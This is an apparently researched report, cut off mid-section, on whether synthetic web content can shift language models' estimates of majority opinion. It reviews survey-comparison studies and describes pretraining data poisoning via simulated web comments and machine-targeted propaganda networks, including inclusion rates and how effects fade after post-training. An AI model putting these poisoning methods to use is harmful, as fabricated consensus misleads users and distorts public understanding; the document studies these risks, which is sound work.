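# Can synthetic content shift what language models take to be majority opinion?

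## What it means for a language model to have a sense of majority opinion

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask chatbots about public opinion directly ("What share of Americans support the death penalty?") or encounter claims about it in other answers, as when a chatbot drafts a speech that begins "Most of us agree". A model's *majority estimate* is its answer to the question of what share of a population holds a view. The model bases this estimate on text rather than a survey of its own, and a growing part of the text on the web is *synthetic content*, which is produced by bots or language models rather than written by a person to express a view. Someone who produces enough synthetic content might therefore be able to change what models report as majority opinion.

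### Preference, fact and majority

A language model can be asked about nuclear power in at least three ways. "Should France build more reactors?" asks for a preference, "Does coal cause more deaths than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity?" asks for a fact, and "What share of French adults want more reactors?" asks for a majority estimate. A model's preference can differ from its majority estimate, just as a committed opponent of nuclear power can correctly estimate how many French adults want more reactors. An experiment in which planted text changes a model's preference therefore doesn't show whether its majority estimate changed too. Most of the relevant experiments measure preferences or factual answers rather than majority estimates.

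Social scientists similarly distinguish between people's own opinions (*first-order opinions*) and their beliefs about what other people think (*second-order beliefs*). A majority estimate is the closest thing a model has to a second-order belief.

### From web text to an answer

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in passages of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe this process for a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. They took most of their text from large public collections of web pages, filtered out spam, repeated passages and unwanted sites, and trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. Such a procedure does not record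 how many people hold a view, so two hundred differently worded posts by one person count as two hundred separate texts.

Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In *post-training*, developers train it further, typically on example conversations and then on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Models seem to acquire knowledge about public opinion before post-training. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their post-trained versions 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. The base models' estimates mostly matched or beat a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share.

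Post-training affects how well different methods recover the opinion distribution from a model. One can ask the model for percentages (*estimation*), or have it answer as many simulated respondents and count the answers (*emulation*). In the largest pair of base and post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested, post-training cut the error of estimation from 22 to 19 percentage points but raised the error of emulation from 27 to 43. The error is the share of answers one would have to change to match the real survey. The researchers attribute the increase to a loss of variety, because the post-trained model's replies resembled one another far more than the base model's did. The post-trained model also made the differences between demographic groups about twice as large as they are among real respondents.

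The two methods can even give different results for which answer is most popular. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict the opinions of national groups. On 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, the answer a model was most likely to give on a group's behalf differed from the one to which it assigned the highest percentage for that group. The combined answers of simulated respondents can also differ from a survey result that is already public. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models answer as each of 340 participants in a 2022 US survey. Among the real participants, 4% disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 34% of those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of those simulated by GPT-5.4-mini. The view of the majority attributed to a model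 therefore depends partly on the question it is asked.

*Retrieval* is the remaining way for text to influence an answer. Many chatbots search the web while answering and add what they find to the model's input. These pages influence the reply without changing the model's parameters, so a poll or propaganda published last week can affect an answer.

### What an estimate can draw on

A model can estimate majority opinion from memorized poll results, the balance of views in its training text, and general reasoning about people. It is hard to tell from the model's answers which of these it used, though a few findings help.

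Memory shows up most clearly on famous surveys. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates a model as worth 50 respondents if its percentages come as close to the truth, on average, as a random poll of 50 people. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and much-cited survey of American adults, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents. On six other survey programmes it was worth between 13 and 79. The much higher score on the best-known survey suggests that its published results were in the model's training data.

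Recall cannot fully explain this accuracy, because the same study also tested the models, without web search, on 250 questions from polls taken after they had all finished training. The models were still worth 7 to 49 respondents and ranked in almost the same order as before. Some of that skill must come from inference, based on what a model has learned about parties, age groups, countries and how people usually answer, but some may come from remembering older polls, since pollsters repeat questions and last year's figure is often a decent estimate of this year's. Accuracy fell for populations with less presence online, such as those covered by the Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro surveys, where even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

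Evidence about the balance of views in text is less direct. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from six datasets used to train three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated strongly (r = 0.88) with the stances the models took. This correlation rests on only eight issues and does not establish that the text caused the models' stances. The study also measured the models' own preferences, not their estimates of public opinion. A model could absorb a progressive tilt from its training text and still correctly report that most voters want lower immigration, if its training data included the polls.

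How far synthetic content can shift a model's estimate of majority opinion probably depends on the mix of sources behind that estimate. On abortion or the death penalty, decades of published polls give a model other evidence to rely on. A new local planning dispute may have no polls, so the estimate has to come from whatever people or machines have written about it. None of these studies tested this expectation.

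### Why counting texts is not counting people

The *corpus share* of a view is the fraction of texts on a question that express it, while the *population share* is the fraction of people who hold it. The two would differ even if people had written all the texts.

The main reason is that a few people do most of the writing. In a representative sample of American adults on Twitter that Pew Research Center followed in the summer of 2021, the most active quarter produced 97% of the tweets. These were real survey participants, so automated accounts cannot explain the concentration. AEI's *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors* cites a survey from just before the 2020 US election in which about 70% of social media users never or rarely posted about political and social issues. The 9% who talked about politics all the time tended to be either very Democratic or very Republican. In the preprint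 *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Lisa Oswald and colleagues describe the same gap between a vocal minority and a silent audience across platforms, periods and cultures. They warn that both citizens and researchers draw wrong conclusions about public opinion from what the minority posts.

Even when every post is sincere, a minority view can look like the majority view if its supporters post more than other users. As a hypothetical example, suppose a quarter of users write 97% of the posts, as in the Pew data, and 60% of these heavy posters hold a view that only 30% of other users hold. Then 37.5% of all users hold the view, but about 59% of the posts support it.

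In Hungary's April 2026 election, the candidate mentioned more often on X lost. *X versus Reality* (Benton, Luo and Choi, 2026) counted 4.16 million posts in the month before the vote that mentioned Viktor Orbán, the sitting prime minister, and 0.80 million that mentioned his challenger Péter Magyar, whose party won. Samples of the posts were about equally favourable to both men. "Magyar" is also the Hungarian word for "Hungarian", which if anything inflates the challenger's count. The comparison is rough because mentioning a candidate doesn't mean voting for him, incumbents attract attention, and bots may have written some of the posts. It shows that the volume of posts can be a misleading guide to majority opinion, but not how often it is.

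Other views are missing from the text altogether. People keep quiet about opinions that could get them fired or, in some countries, imprisoned. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group misjudge what most of them privately think, so the public record contains the misjudgement and little that would correct it. Model developers also remove text. To keep out Kremlin propaganda, Bergmanis and colleagues excluded blacklisted sites, then dropped about 5% of the Russian text by removing whole clusters of documents whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. The second filter worked by topic, so it would have removed text opposing the war in Ukraine as well as text supporting it.

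### A counting benchmark

How much could synthetic text matter if a model did nothing but count? The following formula is this report's own illustration and comes from no study. Let *p* be the real share of people who hold a view, *s* the synthetic part of the texts on the question, and *b* the share of those synthetic texts that back the view. Assume for the moment that human-written text mirrors the population. A model that merely counted texts would then estimate

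q = (1 − s)p + s·b

Suppose 30% of people hold a view (*p* = 0.30) and every text in a campaign supports it (*b* = 1). If a tenth of the texts are synthetic (*s* = 0.1), the estimate *q* is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37. The view looks like a majority once *q* passes one half, which happens when *s* exceeds (0.5 − *p*)/(*b* − *p*) = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The threshold is much lower for views already close to half, at about 0.09 when *p* = 0.45. If the campaign adds some dissent for realism, so that *b* = 0.8, the original threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.40.

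The fraction *s* refers to the texts on one question, so synthetic text could be a negligible part of the whole web and still dominate an obscure subject. If there were 10,000 human texts on a minor regulation, just over 4,000 synthetic ones would make the 30% view look like a majority. If there were ten million human texts on abortion, it would take more than four million.

The assumption that human text mirrors the population is false, as the Twitter figures show. With real data, one would replace *p* with the view's share of the human-written texts. *p* may also change if people read the model's answers and adjust their opinions, a process covered by opinion-dynamics theory.

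Real models also do more than reproduce frequencies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only reproduced frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two solutions. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models (86 million parameters) put 59% on the correct solution. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, which Krestnikov interprets as no preference. A false rule of a different design did fare worse. Mathematics is not opinion, and these models are tiny next to a commercial chatbot. Still, a coordinated campaign resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, so the result gives no reason to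 expect that training by itself would filter out such a campaign.

The shift that pure counting predicts, *s*(*b* − *p*), is best treated as a reference point for majority estimates. A model that has memorized good polls should move less than this, and one that gives extra weight to fluent, confident or recent text could move more.

### The chain from a fake crowd to a reader

A *synthetic crowd* consists of many apparently independent voices that one actor controls or one system generates. For such a crowd to change what a model tells people about majority opinion, someone must publish its text, the text must enter training data or search results, it must influence the model, the effect must survive post-training, and the altered answer must reach people. Testing each step requires a different kind of evidence.

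Investigations of campaigns and counts of bot accounts test whether synthetic content was published. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI-controlled accounts could fabricate a "synthetic consensus", and that some operators already write for machines. For example, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit. This is decent evidence of the operators' intentions, but it provides little evidence about effects on any model.

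To find out whether published text enters training data, researchers have to search the datasets or follow sample text through the pipeline that builds them. *Data poisoning* means placing text in training data to change the trained model, and an attacker can try it without access to the developer's systems. As *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) points out, publishing on the open web is enough, and the same page can later reach a model through retrieval. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on web pages and ran them through a public filtering pipeline. They estimated that an attempt to place text on a randomly chosen crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of getting that text into the training set. Commercial developers keep their filters secret, so the chance for their training sets could be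 higher or lower. For retrieval, the equivalent evidence is a record of which pages a chatbot fetches and cites.

Controlled experiments can test whether the text then moves the model. Experimenters can train two models on data that differ only in the planted text, or ask one model the same question with and without a given document in its prompt. The choice of what to score is crucial. Graf and colleagues tested whether models favoured sentences that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, but did not ask the models what share of drivers prefer each car. Some of the planted passages did make claims about other people, for instance that rural drivers prefer Citroën, but the score combined these with claims about comfort and range.

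Testing whether the effect of planted text survives post-training requires measuring the same model before and after. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, planted text that made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised the preference for the promoted brand by 19 percentage points before post-training and by under 3 points afterwards. Evidence from base models alone can therefore badly overstate the effect users would see. Retrieved text does not have to survive post-training, because it reaches the model after all training is over. Post-training can at most teach a model to give less weight to certain pages.

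Testing the last link requires audits of the chatbots people actually use and experiments on whether reading an answer changes someone's second-order beliefs. Limited reach has constrained manufactured opinion before. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A campaign that worked through a popular chatbot would instead reach whoever asked it about the topic.

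## Comparisons with surveys: how well models estimate what people think

Judging how far synthetic content moves a model's estimate of majority opinion requires knowing how accurate the estimate was to begin with. Researchers measure this by asking a model what share of some population chose each answer to a survey question, then comparing its estimates with the published results. Surveys have errors, and the model's training data may include the results. Nobody can remove the synthetic text that commercial models have already learned from, so these comparisons include any effects of that text.

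### How large the errors are

A common measure is *total variation distance*. For each answer, take the difference between the real and the estimated share, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

TVD = ½ Σ |hᵢ − mᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i, and mᵢ is the model's estimate of that share. Halving the sum avoids counting errors twice, since overestimating one answer means underestimating others. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10% of people chose the four answers to a question, and a model estimated 30, 30, 25 and 15%. The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

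On 59 economic questions from Pew, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.142 between the survey results and the estimates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against 0.271 for a uniform guess. These averages cover the general public and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For the general public alone, the figures were 0.130 and 0.251. The model's error was therefore about half that of a uniform guess, but the model could still misidentify the most popular answer. An error of 0.13 would erase a 26-point lead if it fell entirely between the two leading answers, because each point moved from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two.

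Part of the measured error may reflect real change in opinion. Pew interviewed its panel in September 2019, and the models' training text runs years past that date. A correct estimate of opinion in 2025 would count as an error on any question where Americans had since changed their minds.

Accuracy also varied with politics. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.119 for very liberal Americans, about 65% lower than a uniform guess (0.343). For very conservative Americans its error was 0.174, about 26% lower than a uniform guess (0.235). In the simulated vaccine survey by Huang and Lee, all three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on vaccine safety, by factors of 1.4 to 2.7. Ceron and colleagues found that open training datasets lean left, which could produce this pattern. Conservatives may also vary more in their opinions, which would make them harder to predict. The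 uniform guess was closer for very conservative respondents than for very liberal ones, which suggests that their answers were more evenly spread.

### Asking for percentages or counting simulated people

Claude Opus 4.6 produced its figures by estimation. Emulation, or counting the answers of simulated respondents, worked much worse with post-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues had each of their open models give 100 free-text answers per question, and a second model sorted these into Pew's answer options. The three post-trained models scored between 0.372 and 0.458, worse than a uniform guess, while their base versions scored between 0.248 and 0.274, about the same as one. The second model agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of a test sample, but it sorted answers from both kinds of model, so its errors can't easily explain the gap between them.

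Post-training had a smaller and less consistent effect on estimation. It lowered Qwen3-14B's error from 0.236 to 0.213 but raised the error of the smallest model, Olmo 3 7B, from 0.278 to 0.285.

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) also found that estimation was more accurate than simulating individuals. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to estimate the percentage of the group giving each answer and, separately, had it answer 20 times as a member of the group. The estimates were closer than the simulated answers to the real distribution in 77% of cases. The simulated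 individuals agreed with one another far more than real ones do. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model. It may also have seen some of the results, because its training data end seven months after the survey's release.

The gap may have narrowed in newer models, or it may depend on how researchers set up the simulation. Bang and colleagues had models answer as sixteen different invented people and averaged the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents with this method and 23 when it gave percentages directly. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16 and 20. Using different characters probably adds some of the variety that is missing when a model answers the same prompt 20 times.

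Emulation can also make a population look more decided than it is. In Huang and Lee's data, 26% of the real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. Among the respondents simulated by each of the three models, between 0 and 5% gave that answer. Asking a chatbot what an ordinary voter would say is closer to emulation than to estimation, so it may produce a firm opinion where many voters have none.

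### From respondents to percentage points

Bang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They gave 961 questions from seven older survey programmes to sixteen models from six developers, and asked for percentages without allowing web search. They calculated each model's worth in respondents as follows:

r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answers to a question. V is the average squared error of a poll of one person. A random poll of n people has an average squared error of V/n, so a poll of r = V/G people has the same average squared error as the model.

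On the older questions, the five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, were worth 6 to 8 respondents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was worth 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. Giving every answer the same share was worth 4 respondents on these questions, and copying the real answer from another country was worth 10, more than any of the open models. On the newer polls, taken after training, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents.

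These numbers are easier to judge as percentage points. On a question with two answers, one of which is chosen by a share p of people, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/r). If opinion is split 60/40 and the model is worth 23 respondents, this gives √(0.24/23), or about 10 points. An error that large can make the majority view look like a minority view. If the errors followed a bell curve, this would happen about one time in six, and nearly one time in three if the split were 55/45. With the 60/40 split, a model worth 49 respondents would typically be off by 7 points, and a model worth 6 would be off by 20. A good national poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

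The actual errors, however, do not follow a bell curve. On the median question, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a survey of 59 respondents, which corresponds to an error of about 6 percentage points on a 60/40 split. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error. On those, a typical error would be around 23 points, about the same as if it had given every answer an equal share. Its estimates are therefore usually close, but a user cannot tell from a percentage alone which ones are no better than an uninformed guess.

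The number of respondents a model is worth also depends on how worth is defined. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, proposed an earlier measure, based on how large a simulated sample can get before its margin of error becomes misleadingly narrow. When Bang and colleagues applied an approximate version of this measure to their own data, the models were worth about half as many respondents but ranked in nearly the same order. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than any single number of respondents.

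### Remembered polls

Accuracy varied more between surveys than between most of the models. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2's score on each set of questions with the score of a guess that gives every answer the same share. The last column converts the model's score into points using the formula above.

| Questions | Worth of equal shares | Worth of Claude Fable 5.2 | Typical error on a 60/40 question |
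|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 7.3 | 345 | 3 points |
| OpinionQA (US) | 3.0 | 79 | 6 points |
| European Social Survey | 7.3 | 45 | 7 points |
| International Social Survey Programme | 5.1 | 27 | 9 points |
| Afrobarometer | 3.5 | 17 | 12 points |
| Latinobarómetro | 5.5 | 17 | 12 points |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 3.5 | 13 | 14 points |
| New polls, United States | 4.6 | 54 | 7 points |
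| New polls, other countries | 7.2 | 44 | 7 points |

The model's score on the General Social Survey is hard to explain unless it had memorized the survey's results. Easier questions don't explain the score, because guessing equal shares for every answer did just as well on the European Social Survey, where the model scored only 45. However, the result rests on just 21 questions, and most other models showed a much smaller effect (GPT-6 Astra scored 56).

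Memorized old results for regularly repeated questions, such as presidential approval, do not explain the accuracy on the new polls. When Bang and colleagues removed 16 such questions, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates went from being worth 49 respondents to 48. They also used 246 questions from weekly American polls to test how well models predict differences between groups. For twenty groups, such as women, young voters and Republicans, the model's estimates were worth 27 respondents from each group. With the real overall result in the prompt, its estimates were worth 163. Using the overall result as the answer for every group was worth only 15. The model can't have memorized group results from polls taken after its training, so it must have inferred them from more general knowledge of how these groups differ.

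The experiments do not show whether that knowledge comes from older polls or from ordinary people's writing. The source matters because a campaign can produce posts far more easily than it can alter decades of survey archives.

### Populations with less text online

The lowest scores in the table are for Africa, Latin America and GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. Bang and colleagues attribute the low scores to these populations having little presence online. That explanation is plausible for Afrobarometer, but GlobalOpinionQA also includes the United States, Germany and Japan, so something about its questions probably contributes. The new polls from outside the United States cover Western Europe, Canada and Australia, so they don't show how well models estimate opinion in Africa or Latin America.

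Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, link accuracy more directly to the training text. They tested 35 open base models on World Values Survey questions from 17 countries and territories, and compared each model's accuracy with its general ability, measured by standard benchmarks. General ability accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. They then counted how often each region's ten largest metropolitan areas appeared in a sample of web text used for training. The more often these areas were mentioned, the more reliably accuracy rose with general ability (a rank correlation of 0.8).

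Counting city names is a crude way to measure how much a model could have learned about a country's opinions, and it doesn't show who wrote the text. Still, the finding suggests that the next generation of models will correct current errors less reliably for Myanmar or Pakistan than for Canada. Ziems and colleagues project that training with about 83 times more computing power could nearly eliminate the error for Myanmar, but this extends a trend from small models far beyond the range they tested.

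### Errors that models have in common

Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's estimate helps less than one would expect, because models tend to make similar errors. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed a share by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On average, the squared distance between these two models' estimates and the truth was almost three times the squared distance between the estimates themselves. The combined estimate of all sixteen models was as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone. If the models' errors had been unrelated, it would have been as accurate as a survey of 207.

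All the models were compared with the same polls, so any sampling error in a poll appears as an error they share. For polls of around 1,000 people, sampling error is far too small to explain the overlap in the models' errors. Bang and colleagues suggest that models without web search draw on largely the same public record and lack the same information.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, examined these shared errors. Six models from four families, most of them older than those above, answered 60 questions as randomly chosen residents of twelve countries. Their average answers missed the real shares by 20 points. All six models had 58% of the total variation in error in common, and about two thirds of this common part was the same in every country. For instance, the models would overstate the popularity of one answer everywhere. To confirm this, Zerhoudi measured the average error on each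 question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This cut the error in those five from 19 to 13 points. Subtracting an unrelated question's average error instead made the estimates worse.

Models share these errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Zerhoudi compared pairs of estimates, one clearly wrong and one acceptable, to see whether the models disagreed more about the wrong one. They did in 71% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87%, because an error that affects both countries equally cancels out. A majority estimate is a single share, so its errors don't cancel out in this way.

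Some errors differ between models. In Huang and Lee's simulation, GPT-5.4-mini overstated trust in vaccine safety, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 understated it. On a second question, about federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, all three models tested underestimated the share of people with a great deal of confidence in it. That share was 43% among real respondents and 5%, 14% and 28% among the simulated ones.

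Different companies' models may make the same errors because they learned from the same web pages, in which case text planted on those pages could shift several models at once. The errors may instead come from the survey questions, for example because people answer interviewers differently from how they write online. Planted text would then have little to do with them. An error that repeats across twelve countries seems unlikely to come from twelve separate national debates. It could come from the survey questions, or from a mostly English body of text that shapes the answers for every country.

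### Why everyday norms are easier

Models do much better at predicting what Americans consider appropriate behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of them on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios (R² = 0.89) and were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. Three later models, including GPT-5, did better than 96 to 99% of participants.

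The comparison with people favours the models because participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted an average. Someone who minds chewing gum on a bus may know that others don't. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mainly reporting a shared standard. That argument is reasonable for norms but would make no sense for abortion, where people report their own views.

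A high R² is also easier to reach here than on political questions. The scenarios range from things almost everyone accepts to things almost everyone condemns, so a model can explain most of the variation by getting the extremes right. A study of contested politics would include many questions on which opinion is close to evenly split, where a few percentage points decide which side has the majority. Even with an R² of 0.89, some errors were large. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4, and 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. Errors were correlated across models here too.

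The text that describes norms is probably also more trustworthy. Novels, advice columns and anecdotes show how people react when someone shouts in a lift. The writers rarely have a stake in the matter, and no organised group pays for thousands of posts defending such behaviour. On immigration or taxes, many writers want readers to believe that the majority is on their side. Models' success at estimating norms therefore shows that ordinary text can carry a lot of information about shared attitudes, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate opinion on subjects where someone is trying to distort the record.

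### What people believe about other people

Models can also estimate people's second-order beliefs (what they think others believe), and these beliefs can be badly wrong. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but the average estimate was 43%. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, calculate an average gap of 28.7 percentage points across the countries, a clear case of pluralistic ignorance.

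The researchers asked four models to estimate the perceived share of people willing to pay in each country. One version of the prompt also gave the models the country's average age, income and temperature and the real share of people willing to pay. With this version, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers implied an average gap of 27.3 points between the real and perceived shares, close to the actual gap. The answers of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick implied a gap of 24.0 points, while those of GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash implied gaps only about half the actual size (15.4 and 14.2 points).

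Since the prompt already contained the real willingness, the models had to estimate only the other number in the subtraction. On countries held back for testing, an ordinary regression on the same kind of country data did about as well as Claude, with an average error of 4.8 points compared with Claude's 4.6. The task was harder when the prompt contained only country names, with average errors of 7.6 points for Claude, 8.1 for Llama, 9.0 for GPT-4o mini and 13.0 for Gemini.

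Giving the models each country's real willingness along with its name reduced the errors of Claude and Llama to 5.4 points. It raised the errors of GPT-4o mini and Gemini to 13.8 and 14.9 points, because their estimates of what people believed about others' willingness moved too close to the real figures. These two models had trouble distinguishing first-order opinions from second-order beliefs, even though the prompt explained the difference.

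Powdthavee and Geiger ran several tests to see whether the models had simply memorized the survey:

- They removed one kind of information at a time. Leaving out the real willingness raised the average error by 1.5 points for Claude and 2.2 for Llama, so both models made some use of it.
- They reversed the willingness figures, giving low values to countries with high willingness and high values to the others. This raised the error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. For Claude the increase was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance.
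- They swapped the names of rich and poor countries while leaving the other data in place. If the models had looked up a memorized figure for each name, their errors should have grown. They hardly changed.

The authors conclude that the models inferred the answers from the information in the prompt. The evidence for this is good for GPT-4o mini, which did fairly well from country names alone even though its reported training data end in October 2023, four months before the survey results appeared in a journal. The evidence is less clear for Claude, whose training data extend to July 2024, after publication. If Claude relied on the willingness figures as heavily as the authors believe, reversing them should have made its estimates less accurate than it did. Claude may therefore have had some knowledge of the individual countries, although swapping the names should then have caused larger errors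 too. The tests make it unlikely that the models memorized a table of results, but they do not show where Claude's estimates came from.

All four models were again more accurate for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet, but each factor alone explained at most about a quarter of the differences in accuracy between countries.

The study did not ask the models for majority estimates. Someone who asks a chatbot whether most people would pay to fight climate change wants the real figure, 69%, rather than the common mistaken estimate of 43%. A model could have learned both, the real figure from reports about the survey and the mistaken one from what people write when they assume others don't care. Which figure it gives when asked in passing remains untested. The mistake can also arise within a conversation. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that AI agents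 misjudged a group after watching it talk.

### Do models assume that others agree with them?

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 by giving people short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, the choice was whether students in a course should write papers alone or in groups. Those who preferred to work alone thought that 67% of people would do the same, while those who preferred groups thought that 46% would work alone.

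In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The models played 40 different students. When free to choose, they nearly always picked the same option in a given story, so there was no second group to compare. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and then asked what percentage of people would agree. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories. Averaged over all four, the assigned choice shifted the estimate by about 8 points for GPT-4 and Llama 2 and about 14 for Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral, compared with 19 for the people in the original study. Shifts in individual stories ranged from zero to 40 points, the largest being Mixtral's in a story about signing a form in a supermarket.

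A follow-up experiment casts doubt on the idea that the models were projecting a view of their own. When the prompt included an argument against the assigned choice, the effect in the supermarket story reversed in all four models. Their estimates of what most people would do followed the argument in the prompt, whichever choice they had been assigned. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering weakened the effect in some models and stories but not in others.

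All four models are several generations old, and it is unclear whether current ones behave the same way. More importantly, because the choice came from the prompt, the results do not establish whether a preference acquired in training carries over into a model's majority estimates. If it does, planted text that changes only a model's preferences could also shift its majority estimates.

### When little but the balance of text is left

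A real poll on the exact question is far more informative than a model's own estimate. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 questions that an American pollster had repeated within five weeks. The earlier result predicted the later one as accurately as a sample of 286 respondents would, while models without the earlier result were only as accurate as samples of 18 to 86. When six of the models received the earlier result in the prompt, they adjusted it by only about one point on average. If models generally treat published polls this way, a model with access to a recent poll should mostly follow it, no matter how many posts claim otherwise. A chatbot that searches the web could also defer to a fabricated poll.

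Models are less accurate without such a poll. On the weekly poll questions, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 75 people for questions that appeared in more than one report, and a poll of 28 for those that appeared only once. On a 60/40 split, those sample sizes give typical errors of 6 and 9 points. Even the questions that appeared once concerned American national politics, about which there are many similar polls. For a controversy that began last month, a model may have no earlier figure, and results on related topics are of limited help. Showing Claude Fable 5.2 the results of 29 other questions from the same week's polls by other firms raised the equivalent sample size only from 30 to 31 respondents.

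Models probably estimate local opinion less accurately, but the studies described here cannot confirm this because they all compare models with surveys of whole countries or of large groups within them. Few pollsters ask about a town's bypass or a county's school closures, and national averages may be a poor guide to local views. Powdthavee and Geiger cite earlier work in which Americans' misjudgement of support for climate policy varied between regions, from around 10% to over 30%.

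The evidence on small languages is also indirect. The low scores for Afrobarometer and the weak link that Ziems and colleagues found for Myanmar concern populations rather than languages, and English text may be a poor source on those populations. The counting formula gives a firmer reason for concern. If a language has only 500 human-written texts on a question and 30% of them express a view, about 200 synthetic texts would be enough to make that view look like the majority's.

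An inaccurate estimate is not necessarily easy to manipulate. A model with no information about a dispute may default to a cautious even split, or to what people in similar places tend to think, and planted text would then matter only if it displaced that default. The surveys can identify where a model has the least other information to weigh against such text, which is on new, local and unpolled questions and on those debated mainly in languages with little data. Experiments are needed to determine whether the text then changes the model's answer.

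## Prompt experiments: what models infer from the voices in front of them

The simplest way to test whether planted text changes an answer is to change only the prompt. Experimenters show a model one post, ten posts or a whole discussion, ask the same question each time, and compare the answers. A chatbot that searches the web or summarises comments also answers from text it has just read. Nearly all of these experiments use factual questions, and only one of those below measures what the model takes to be the majority opinion.

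### What ten voices are worth

Ten posts in favour of a bypass are useful evidence of local opinion if ten residents wrote them separately. If one resident wrote all ten, they are worth no more than one post. Between these extremes, a standard formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from the statistics of forecasting gives the number of independent voices that k related ones are worth:

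k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two voices, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (copies). With ρ = 0.1, two hundred posts carry less information than ten unrelated people would, and adding more posts would never raise the equivalent above ten. On a question that splits people 60/40, a sample of ten has a typical error of about 15 percentage points. Even this equivalent is too high for a synthetic crowd, because its operator chose the message and the posts are not a sample of anyone's opinions.

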